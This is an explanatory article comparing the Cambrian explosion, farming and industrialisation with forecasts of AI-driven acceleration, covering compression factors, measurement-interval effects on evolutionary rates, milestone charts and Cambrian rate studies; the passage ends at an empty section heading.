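# The Cambrian explosion, farming and industrialisation as analogues for an AI-driven acceleration

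## What is being compared, and what "years into days" means

Change on Earth sped up with the Cambrian explosion, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Some economists and AI forecasters treat these episodes as precedents. They argue that if the pace of change has jumped before, advanced artificial intelligence could make it jump again, perhaps far enough that years of progress take days. One difficulty with the comparison is that a different quantity sped up each time. In the Cambrian, animals diversified faster. Hundreds of millions of years later, with farming, the human population began to grow faster, and in the last two centuries or so incomes did too.

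The Cambrian explosion took place about 550 million years ago, according to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson. New species and new body plans appeared faster. Body plans are the basic layouts that large groups of animals share (insects and crabs, for instance, have jointed legs and an outer skeleton). Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago and the industrial era roughly 200 years ago, according to *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. Population grew faster with farming, and output per person grew faster with industry. The dates depend partly on definition. In the curves Hanson fitted to two million years of estimated world output, farming overtook hunting as the larger part of the economy only around 5000 BC, thousands of years after the first crops.

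Historians measure growth by population for the farming era and by income for the industrial era because most earlier societies were Malthusian, meaning that extra output led to more people and left income per person about the same. Suppose a better plough raises the harvest by 20% in a valley that feeds 1,000 people. Everyone eats better for some years, but more children survive, and once the population reaches 1,200 each person has only as much food as before. Population has grown by 20%, while income per person hasn't changed. Hanson argues that population is therefore a fair record of technology for most of human history, and that this became less true only in the last century or so, when wealth began to grow faster than population. The economic historian Brad DeLong used the same reasoning to turn population estimates into estimates of world output going back to one million BC. Estimates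 of ancient output are thus mostly converted population estimates, and any errors in the population estimates carry over.

Nothing similar connects animals to economies. Hanson's table does begin with the size of the largest animal brain, which doubled about every 34 million years, but he warns that this is not obviously growth in world output. The series also doesn't measure the Cambrian explosion itself, because it only begins there.

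### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per unit of time. A town of 1,000 people that gains 30 in a year has grown at 3% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For low rates, it is about 70 divided by the percentage, so it is 23 years at 3% a year and 700 years at 0.1%. The shortcut fails at high rates. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled every seven months, which they convert into growth of over 200% a year. Dividing 70 by 200 gives about four months rather than seven.

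Exponential growth is growth at a constant proportional rate, so the doubling time stays the same. At 3% a year, 100 becomes 200 after 23 years, 400 after 47 and 800 after 70. The absolute increases get larger, which is why "exponential" often means "accelerating" in everyday speech, even though the proportional rate is constant.

In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises over time, so doubling times shrink. World output grew this way for most of the past two thousand years. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses DeLong's estimates to list how long each doubling took from AD 0 onward: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years and the one after that has taken longer, so on these figures the acceleration stopped about half a century ago.

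Hyperbolic growth is a special case of superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's size:

growth rate = a × Y^B

Here Y is the size of the economy or population and a is a constant. The exponent B, the scale effect, sets how strongly size raises the growth rate. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. This endless series adds up to 200 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity. A weaker scale effect only postpones that date. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the total is about 341 years.

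A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a finite date, and no real economy can do that, so the curve must stop fitting before then. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to world output reached infinity in 2004. Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, as it would in an economy whose growth rate rose by one percentage point every century.

### The arithmetic of compression

The compression factor is how many times faster progress runs than before. It equals the time that some amount of progress used to take divided by the time it takes now. A century of progress in a decade and a decade of progress in a year are both a factor of 10, although the second sounds faster. A year of progress in a day is a factor of 365.

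Hanson put the current doubling time of the world economy at roughly 15 years. At 365 times the speed, the economy would double about every 15 days. Growth of 4.7% a year would become 4.7% a day, and output would multiply about twenty-million-fold in twelve months. At 10 times the speed, the economy would double every 18 months and grow by about 59% a year. That would still be startling, but it is a much weaker claim than turning years into days.

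In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought illustrate a factor of 10 by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours. At a factor of 365, it would last about 51 minutes. Because people themselves do not speed up, MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to one in which technology keeps its old pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At a factor of 365, the waking day would be under three minutes.

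### What forecasters have claimed, and about what

Several of the best-known forecasts imply a tenfold speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, chiefly because AI research labour is growing so much faster than human research labour. They count science, engineering and other intellectual advances as technological progress, and add that a century in a decade may be an understatement. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

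Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower guess in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He was open to 1,000 years' worth in the same period but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in a single year, although both would mean a speedup of at least 100 times. The two positions are consistent because he assumes that some delay is unavoidable. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others, although many can run side by side. A decade is long enough to fit these delays, but a year may not be, and a day certainly would not be. On Amodei's reasoning, biology could therefore run a hundred times faster over ten years without fitting a year's progress into a day. In January 2026 he extended the prospect to scientific and economic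 progress, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?*.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get more capability out of the same computing power. He puts the existing trend at about threefold a year, or 100,000-fold in a decade, and expects automated researchers to make a decade of progress at that rate in a year or less. The second is about the individual automated researcher, which he expects to think at 100 times human speed and so do a year's work in a few days. He expects the field as a whole to speed up far less than the individual researcher. He imagines a million times more research effort producing only about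 ten times the progress, because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. He rules out an overnight explosion for the same reason.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has come closest to speaking of days. On 1 December 2026 he said that start-ups already do in a weekend or an afternoon what would once have felt like years of work, as Business Standard reported in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Even one year's work in a weekend would be a speed-up of about 180 times, but Altman was describing product development, and his comparison was based on impression rather than measurement. Five days later he told a podcast that one year of AI-assisted work could rival 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). That range includes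 a year of progress in a day, a factor of 365. He named computing power as the bottleneck and said that institutions might not absorb advances as fast as machines produce them. He also conceded that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval before it reached patients.

Some headlines go further. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* analyses AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI transforms the world within a few years. Taken literally, a decade in a day would be a speed-up of about 3,650 times.

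Hanson is the only one of these forecasters who applies a factor in the hundreds to the whole world economy. He estimates that if the next speed-up resembles the earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. It now doubles every 15 years, so growth would be roughly 340 to 600 times faster, and "years into days" describes his result almost literally. He has little confidence in it, writing that the record "weakly suggests" such a change.

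The closest thing to a measured factor is much smaller. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). The estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure. *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on that point. Amodei had already written in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, but he gave no number (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

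Some economists expect hardly any compression. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies in which AI adds a few percent to world output over a decade. A gain of 3% spread over ten years would raise annual growth from 3% to about 3.3%, or by a factor of 1.1.

| Source | Quantity | Claim | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low economic estimates in O'Neill and colleagues | World output | A few percent extra over a decade | About 1.1 |
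| METR, in Rodriguez | Anthropic's AI, on easily measured tasks | Two years of progress in one | 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 | 10 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology and science, broadly | A century in less than a decade | Over 10 |
| Aschenbrenner | Algorithmic progress in AI | A decade in a year or less | 10 or more |
| Aschenbrenner | Work of one automated researcher | A year in a few days | About 100 |
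| Altman, in Business Standard | Product-building by start-ups | Years in a weekend or an afternoon | 180 or more |
| Altman, in EconoTimes | Scientific progress | 100 to 1,000 years in one | 100 to 1,000 |
| Hanson | World output | Doubling in 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, not 15 years | 340 to 600 |

### Three separate questions

The phrase "years into days" combines three separate questions: whether growth can speed up again, by what factor, and how long the shift to the faster rate takes.

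It is not obvious that growth can speed up again. World output has taken longer to double since 1975, and Hanson allows that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits. Even if another acceleration is possible, its size is a separate question. A rise in growth from 3% to 6% a year would be historic, but it would only double the rate.

The length of the transition is a separate quantity. If growth climbs from 3% to 30% a year, the factor is 10 whether the climb takes a century or six months. But a century gives several generations time to adjust, while a parliament may not pass a budget in six months. A passage from Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, describes an economy that doubles in about a month, after a transition of ten years or less. Amodei likewise expects biology to progress ten times faster but rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within "seconds or days".

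The researcher Tom Davidson estimates that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains. In his model, capabilities rise continuously over that period.

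## How rates are measured over long periods, and how the measuring interval distorts them

Every compression factor is one rate divided by another, and the two rates are often measured over very different lengths of time. Palaeontologists measure change over millions of years, archaeologists over centuries and economists over single years. Biologists have known for decades that measured rates of evolution are higher over short intervals than over long ones, even when evolution has not sped up. This effect is large enough to create an apparent acceleration on its own.

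### Darwins and haldanes

In 1949 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin as a unit of evolutionary rate. One darwin is a change in size by a factor of e, about 2.7, per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average values of a trait at the start and the end, ln is the natural logarithm, and Δt is the interval in millions of years. Because of the logarithms, the unit measures proportional change, so a mouse and an elephant that each grow by 10% in the same time have the same rate. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins. At that rate, a trait takes about 17 million years to double.

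Haldane also remarked that selection works generation by generation, on the variation within a population. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich built a second unit on that remark and named it the haldane. It is a change of one standard deviation per generation, the standard deviation being the typical distance of individuals from the average:

rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (s × I)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logged measurements within the population, and I is the number of generations.

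In *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, Gingerich (2001) calculates how fast human height changed over one generation. He puts the average height of his own generation at 170.7 cm and that of his students at 171.6 cm, or 5.140 and 5.145 in natural logarithms. The difference of 0.005 is a tenth of the standard deviation of 0.05, so the rate is 0.1 haldanes. If a generation lasts 25 years, the same change is 200 darwins, which is 5,000 times Haldane's figure for horses. At that rate, people would be more than 12 metres tall within 10,000 years. Gingerich does not claim that the increase is evolutionary, since better food could explain it. The rate is correct for one generation but cannot be extrapolated to the 400 generations in 10,000 years.

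### Why rates fall as the interval lengthens

Gingerich compiled evolutionary rates from many studies. Rates from historical records, which spanned 10 to 100 generations, were around 0.1 to 0.01 haldanes. Rates from fossils, which spanned 100 to a million generations, ranged from 0.01 down to a millionth of a haldane. When he plotted rate against interval on logarithmic axes, the fossil rates fell along a line with a slope of −1.02, so an interval ten times longer went with a rate about ten times lower.

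The same fossils can give very different rates of evolution depending on the interval over which change is measured. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022), Gingerich combined measurements of 233 skulls from the human lineage over 3.2 million years. Over the whole period, brain size grew at 0.416 darwins, or about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. He then compared every pair of dates and extrapolated to an interval of one generation, which gave a rate of 0.152 standard deviations per generation, roughly 1,500 times as high. If brain size had changed that much in the same direction every generation, the total change would have been more than 19,000 standard deviations, rather than the actual 13 or so.

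One explanation is that most steps cancel out. Gingerich simulated lineages that all change by 0.1 standard deviations per generation and differ only in direction. The table shows the calculated change in such lineages over 100 generations.

| Direction of the steps | Net change, in standard deviations | Measured rate per generation | Slope of rate against interval (log scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
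| Always the same | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random | About 1 | About 0.01 | −0.5 |
| Reversed every generation | At most 0.1 | At most 0.001 | −1 |

An experiment on mice supports this. For 23 generations, D. S. Falconer bred six lines for large size, six for small size and six without selection. In the lines bred for size, rates hardly fell as the interval lengthened (slopes of −0.24 and −0.15), because selection kept changing size in the same direction. In the unselected lines, where gains in one generation were often lost in the next, the slope was −0.84. Gingerich thinks that wild species resemble the unselected mice because body size has limits. The smallest and largest living mammals, a 3-gram shrew and the blue whale, are about 100 standard deviations apart. At 0.1 standard deviations per generation, lineages wandering at random would fill that range in about 65,000 generations, less than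 1% of the time since modern mammals appeared. After that they could only move back and forth within it.

The other explanation is arithmetical. A rate is an amount of change divided by an interval, so a plot of rate against interval has the interval on both axes. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the interval, doubling the interval halves the rate, and the slope on log scales is exactly −1. *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025) shows that this slope is always one less than the slope of change against interval, also on log scales. Rates therefore stay level only if change accumulates in proportion to time, and they rise with the interval only if change accelerates.

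De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six datasets that biologists had cited as evidence of a divide between short-term and long-term evolution. One of the six recorded changes within a single generation, mainly in harvested fish, so it could not show evolution between generations. Its slope of rate against time was −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1. Across the six datasets, the spread of the time intervals alone accounted for 99.5% of the differences in slope. That figure drops to 39% without one large dataset of vertebrate body sizes.

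The two explanations overlap, since reversals are one reason why change doesn't accumulate. Biologists still disagree about what can be learned from the slopes. Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution?*, argues that changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and that on still longer scales the slope moves towards −0.5, as it would for a random walk. De Lisle and Svensson tested this on the body-size data and found little support for it, because the best-fitting line had seven breaks, whereas Hansen's three modes would need two.

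### What measurement error does

Errors of measurement make short-term rates higher still. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, begin by adding an error, ε, to each of the two measurements behind a rate:

measured rate = | (x₂ − x₁)/(t₂ − t₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)/(t₂ − t₁) |

The measured rate is the true rate of change plus the measurement error divided by the time elapsed. A biologist measuring a bone makes much the same error whether the bone is a century old or a million years old, so the error stays about the same size while the time it is divided by varies enormously. Suppose that a trait has not changed at all, but two measurements of it differ by 0.1 log units, or about 10%. If the measurements are a million years apart, the measured rate is 0.1 darwins. If they are a century apart, it is 1,000 darwins, so the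 same error produces a rate 10,000 times higher over the shorter interval.

To see how much of the published pattern could arise in this way, O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted a model with three parts:

rate = h/t + mt + b

The interval is t, h/t is the curve that constant error would produce, b is a constant true rate, and mt allows the true rate to rise or fall steadily with time. They applied the equation to five datasets, covering mutations in mitochondrial DNA, Gingerich's early collection of body measurements, vertebrate body size, the rate at which new species form in evolutionary trees, and recent extinctions. In all five, the best fit included a positive h, and h/t supplied most of the rate at short intervals. As a control, they simulated 25,000 evolutionary trees that branched at one fixed rate, with no errors in the data. In these simulations b accounted for most of the rate, as it should.

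They then split each published rate into an amount of change and an interval, randomly reassigned the amounts among the intervals, and recalculated the rates. In a shuffled set, the change in a population of water fleas over one summer might be divided by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. Shuffling removes any real link between time and evolution. Yet in the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, a model fitted to the shuffled data explained on average 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% for the model fitted to the real data. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Shuffling reduced the fit more for the mitochondrial data, so more of that pattern reflects a real relation between change and time.

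O'Meara and Beaulieu conclude that the pattern is an artefact of error. The shuffling test cannot quite establish this, because it works by removing the link between change and elapsed time, and a species that fluctuates around a fixed optimum has no such link to remove. De Lisle and Svensson simulated lineages of this kind and got a slope of −1 from the fluctuations alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the noise comes from imprecise measurement and how much from real fluctuation. Either way, a high rate over a short recent interval is not evidence that evolution has sped up.

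Comparing rates over equal intervals avoids most of the distortion. Tree-ring researchers measure growth over a similar number of years in old and new wood. One analysis of bird extinctions used rolling 100-year windows and, against expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present. Equal windows are rarely possible for the distant past. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran to earliest Cambrian* acknowledges that Cambrian rates depend on how many million years a researcher allows for the change. Similarly, an average growth rate for foragers over tens of thousands of years hides any booms and crashes within that period.

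### Tools against animals

The interval effect could by itself make human technology seem to change faster than animals evolve, because archaeologists work with centuries and palaeontologists with much longer spans. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) collected 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the bore of clay pipes, and compared them in darwins with 503 rates for animal bodies.

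The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, a ratio of about 1.5. But both sets of rates fell as the measuring interval lengthened, so Perreault fitted a line to each set on log scales and read off the typical rates at matching intervals.

| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages, intervals mixed | 4,709 | 3,187 | 1.5 |
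| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1 |
| One year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.85 | 5.7 |

Measured rates of change are higher for culture than for biology, but the ratio between them depends on the interval. The rates are close over one year. Over 1,000 years, a typical artefact dimension changes by 42% and a typical animal dimension by 6%. The interval affects the measured rate much more than whether the change is cultural or biological. The rate for artefacts is 63 times higher over one year than over a thousand, but this difference doesn't show whether artefacts began to change faster at any point. Perreault suggests that the use of shorter measuring intervals towards the present explains at least part of the apparent acceleration of technology in the archaeological record.

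O'Meara and Beaulieu distrust plots of rate against interval even after corrections like this one. But error alone would give a slope of −1, and Perreault's slopes are shallower, at about −0.6 for artefacts and −0.8 for animals. De Lisle and Svensson's rule implies that change was accumulating in both, and faster in artefacts. Perreault thinks his figures, if anything, understate sudden cultural change. When the pottery at a site changes completely, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the potters adopted a new style or new people arrived, so such cases tend to be missing from his data. His sample covers only the dimensions of objects, so it does not show how quickly institutions change or computers improve.

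### Charts of milestones

The boldest attempts to put all of history on one curve list major events and plot the gaps between them, rather than measuring a trait. The best known is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. It plots the time from each event to the next against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, from the origin of life to the computer.

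Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, print the list of 27 events behind this line of work, which Kurzweil shares with the forecaster Theodore Modis. It runs from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, and it includes the Cambrian explosion, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution as three points among the rest. They also print a list of 20 events that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled separately. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, fitted a formula to the first list:

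events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The formula's reciprocal gives the gap to the next event, which is about half the time left until 2029. For the Renaissance, that is roughly 270 years, compared with the list's gap of 314 years to the Industrial Revolution. The fit has an R² of 0.9989, where 1 would be perfect. Panov's list gives almost the same curve, with the rate becoming infinite in 2027.

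Much of the close fit across ten billion years comes from the way the chart works. The gap after an event 1,000 years ago cannot be longer than 1,000 years, because the next event on the list has already happened, so long gaps are possible only far back in time. Events spaced evenly, say one every hundred million years, would form a flat line, so the slope also depends on the listed events becoming more closely spaced towards the present. The Modis–Kurzweil list gets denser very regularly, with two to four events in every tenfold step in age from ten billion years ago to a hundred years ago. Fifteen of its 27 events fall within the last million years, which is 0.01% of the period covered.

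The density of recent events on such lists could mean that more has happened lately, or that people know more about recent times and find them more important. Suppose a woman of 64 lists the turning points of her life and comes up with events 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. Each gap is half the age of the event before it. If she plots the rate of events against years before the present on log scales, she gets a straight line that implies an infinite rate today, even though the pattern comes only from her remembering recent events better. If she repeats the exercise in ten years, the date of the infinite rate will be ten years later. Panov's list shows a similar pattern in places. Its last entry is the collapse of the Communist bloc, listed on a par with the origin of life and the extinction of the dinosaurs.

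The logarithmic axes hide most of the disagreement about dates. As Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out, doubling or halving a value barely moves a point on such a chart. The Modis–Kurzweil list dates the Cambrian explosion to 430 million years ago, some 120 million years later than Hanson does. On an axis that spans ten orders of magnitude, correcting the date would move the point by about 1% of its length.

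Kurzweil answered the charge of picking convenient events with a second chart, based on lists from 15 other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, according to the blog panoramagr (2008). It also showed a straight line. Modis, who had assembled most of these lists, objected that the sources were not independent. One of the 15 was his own average of 13 of the others, and many covered only part of the period, according to a critique reposted by Reconcilosophy (2018). Even independent lists would share one bias, because all their compilers lived at about the same time.

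In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present, where it implied a major innovation every few weeks, and asked where all the breakthroughs were. Kevin Kelly argued on his blog The Technium that any chart of this type will place the explosion at "now", whenever someone draws it. Kurzweil accepted part of this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that the "only point of these graphs is that there has been acceleration". He bases his forecasts on other charts, which plot computing power against ordinary calendar time.

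Under the Weber–Fechner law, people perceive differences in proportion rather than in absolute amounts, so a decade looks long from close by and short from far away. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev grants that this alone can produce a hyperbolic series of events, but argues that the series mainly reflects a real acceleration. Bellina and colleagues offer a mechanism. If each innovation combines earlier ones, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of innovations, and the rate of new events follows the kind of curve that Korotayev fitted. Such a curve could therefore arise without any bias in the list of events, but the model takes the listed events as its data, so it does not show that the list is unbiased.

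Better support comes from counts that don't depend on anyone's judgment of which events were important. World population, one such count, followed a hyperbola from AD 1 to 1958, as Bellina and colleagues recount, but the count does not reach back to the Cambrian. Korotayev (2022) also cites a finding that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between each of Panov's revolutions in the human era and the next. This follows automatically once both series fit hyperbolas that end near the same date, so it is not independent confirmation. American patents, which an office records one by one, have grown exponentially since 1800, with no sign of a hyperbola.

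The predicted dates of the singularity are less reliable than the growth curve itself. Bellina and colleagues note that an analyst using population data up to Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and one in Napoleon's time only 30. In their model, growth becomes infinite only because the equations treat time as continuous. When the model advances in separate steps, growth is explosive but stays finite. Korotayev thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change begins a long decline.

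## The Cambrian explosion: how much faster evolution ran, and for how long

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. Within roughly 20 million years, most of the major groups of living animals had left their first fossils, including arthropods (which today include insects, spiders and crabs), molluscs, and chordates, the group that includes vertebrates. Live Science's *Complex life emerged before the Cambrian explosion* gives the length of the explosion as 13 to 25 million years. The preceding period, the Ediacaran, lasted almost 100 million years, and many of its soft-bodied animals resembled nothing alive today.

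Researchers may measure different things when they estimate how fast evolution ran during the Cambrian explosion. They may count genera (groups of closely related species, such as horses and zebras), compare the variety of body plans, or estimate how quickly anatomical traits or genes changed. Animals may also seem to appear suddenly partly because they had become more likely to leave fossils.

In *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation*, Kröger, Franeck and Rasmussen (2019) counted genera in 173,293 fossil finds from the Cambrian and the two periods after it, the Ordovician and the Silurian, sorted into intervals averaging 2.3 million years. To allow for genera missing from the record, they used a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many of those they catch again. New genera appeared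 at a much higher rate in the Cambrian than afterwards, and the rate varied more widely before dropping at the end of the period, about 485 million years ago. But Cambrian genera also died out quickly, so new ones added less to the total than their numbers suggest. Their life expectancy was about 5 million years late in the period, compared with more than 10 million in the Ordovician and Silurian. A massive rise in the number of genera came only in the middle of the Ordovician, some 50 million years after the Cambrian explosion.

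The Cambrian explosion looks sudden partly because its fossils are better preserved than earlier ones. *Dawn of segmented bilaterians unveiled by soft-bodied fossils in microbial pseudomorphs* (Han, 2026) describes segmented animals from the very base of the Cambrian in South China, where microbes replaced the bodies and kept their shape. Most undisputed body fossils of segmented animals are younger, probably because earlier ones rarely survived. *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland* (McIlroy, 2026) reports a likely relative of comb jellies that was buried under volcanic ash about 551 million years ago. This fossil supports the view that animals had been evolving long before the Cambrian.

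Preservation cannot easily explain the order in which fossils appear, however. Budd and Mann (2020), in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, list five steps:

- the first animals, about 571 million years ago
- tracks of animals with muscles, 566 million
- tracks of bilaterians, the animals with matching left and right sides, about 556 million
- complex burrows, 546 million
- the first clear members of a large modern subgroup of bilaterians, about 535 million

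Each step depends on the earlier ones, and the steps appear in the fossil record in the expected order, roughly 10 million years apart. Budd and Mann simulated the record 100,000 times and found that this order becomes very unlikely if groups typically existed for more than about 10 million years before leaving a fossil. They conclude that the fossils reflect a real diversification.

### From a family tree to a rate for each branch

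Good Cambrian fossils are too scattered for anyone to read rates of evolution directly from the rocks. Researchers therefore work mostly from living animals. They compare genes or anatomy, build a family tree, and infer on which branch each change took place. Fossils supply dates for some of the points where branches split. The rate for a branch then follows from a simple relation:

changes per character = rate × duration

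A character here is one position in a gene or one anatomical trait. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 characters changed along a branch that began 550 million years ago and ended 540 million years ago. The rate is 0.003 changes per character per million years. If the average for the whole tree is 0.0006, this branch evolved five times as fast as average. But if the branch really began 590 million years ago, the same 30 changes took 50 million years, and the rate is only 0.0006, equal to the average.

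A strict molecular clock assumes that every branch of the evolutionary tree evolves at the same rate, while a relaxed clock lets each branch have its own. A relaxed clock combines models of how genes change, how trees branch and how much rates vary between branches. A computer then searches for the dates and rates that best fit the genetic data and the fossils. Genetic data alone cannot distinguish a branch that evolved quickly over a short time from one that evolved slowly over a long time, so any dispute about when animals originated is also a dispute about how fast they evolved.

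Molecular clocks usually place the origin of bilaterians tens of millions of years before their first fossils. Budd and Mann found one possible reason by simulating 40 family trees, each 100 million years old, and estimating their ages with a widely used program. The program overestimated the age of groups that had grown unusually large. By their calculation, a group twice the expected size that originated 545 million years ago would be dated to about 625 million years ago. More genetic data reduced the error. Overestimating ages in this way would lengthen the earliest branches and make early evolution look slower than it was.

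### A tenfold peak that began before the Cambrian

Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, applied relaxed clocks to animals as a whole. They used 203 genes from 66 kinds of animals and their close relatives, and 2,232 anatomical and developmental characters, most recorded as present or absent. The tree covers 16 phyla (major groups such as arthropods and molluscs). On average, a lineage changed in about 1.3 of the 2,232 characters per million years.

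Anatomical evolution was fastest around the end of the Ediacaran and the very start of the Cambrian. Most of the fastest branches fall within the 10 million years before the Cambrian began, and they include the lineages that led to all animals and to the two main divisions of bilaterians. Molecular rates peaked earlier, in the middle of the Ediacaran. Differences in molecular rate explained only 7% of the variation in anatomical rate.

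Because estimated rates of evolution depend on the dates used, Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on three timescales. The main timescale places the origin of animals in the early to middle Ediacaran, an older one places it before the Ediacaran, and a younger one places it 565 million years ago. Anatomical rates peaked close to the start of the Cambrian on all three. The timing of the molecular peak varied more, and on the youngest timescale it moved into the early Cambrian.

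Peak rates were generally on the order of ten times the background rate, even on the most compressed timescale, but they varied widely. The branch leading to arthropods changed anatomically at about 91 times the average rate for the tree, while the fastest branch for genetic change reached only 2.1 times the average. Guo and colleagues conclude that there was no specifically Cambrian explosion in the rate of evolution. In their account, the new features evolved mostly in the Ediacaran, over tens of millions of years, and the number of species and ways of life grew later.

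Guo and colleagues trust the rise in rates more than the fall that follows, and write that they have "no confidence" in the apparent slowdown. Researchers choose species for such trees to settle how the oldest groups are related, so most of the branching is old. The number of lineages in the tree grew from 4.6% of the final total 600 million years ago to 67.7% by 500 million years ago. Later branches are therefore long, so the interval effect lowers their measured rates, and the method also misses some of the changes along them. Their doubt also applies to the factor of ten, because if the later rates are too low, so is the background rate with which the peak is compared.

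### Arthropods and trilobites

An earlier study of arthropods, Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe's *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion* (2013), found a smaller speed-up. It estimated that arthropod anatomy evolved about 4 times faster during the explosion than at any later time, and arthropod genes about 5.5 times faster. Many lineages evolved quickly at once, which has not happened since. Moving the origin of arthropods to 542 or 650 million years ago changed the estimates little, although Budd and Mann point out that the initial burst shrinks as the assumed origin gets older.

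Lee argued in The Conversation that evolution at about five times the usual rate could explain the Cambrian explosion, whereas some scientists had speculated that Cambrian animals evolved hundreds or thousands of times faster than modern ones. A fivefold rate sustained for 20 million years produces 100 million years' worth of change, and whales and bats diverged from a shrew-like ancestor in perhaps 65 million. Natural selection can produce such a rate, since mammals that colonise islands also evolve a few times faster than their mainland relatives.

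Arthropods may not be typical, however, because they had the highest rate of anatomical evolution of any phylum in Guo and colleagues' tree. The sampling problem affects this study too, since it uses about 50 species to represent what are probably millions of living arthropod species.

Trilobites, extinct arthropods with hard outer skeletons, offer a way round that problem because they left so many fossils. Paterson, Edgecombe and Lee, in *Trilobite evolutionary rates constrain the duration of the Cambrian explosion*, observe that trilobites appear abruptly about 521 million years ago, already diverse and widespread. The researchers measured more than 100 traits in more than 100 species, and several statistical models all gave a uniform rate of evolution throughout the Cambrian record, according to Flinders University's *New twist in the ‘Big Bang’ theory* (2019). Paterson and colleagues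 infer that the explosion was largely over when trilobites first appeared and had lasted about 20 million years. Their data cannot show how fast evolution ran during the explosion, because no trilobite fossils survive from that period.

### The Jiangchuan fossils

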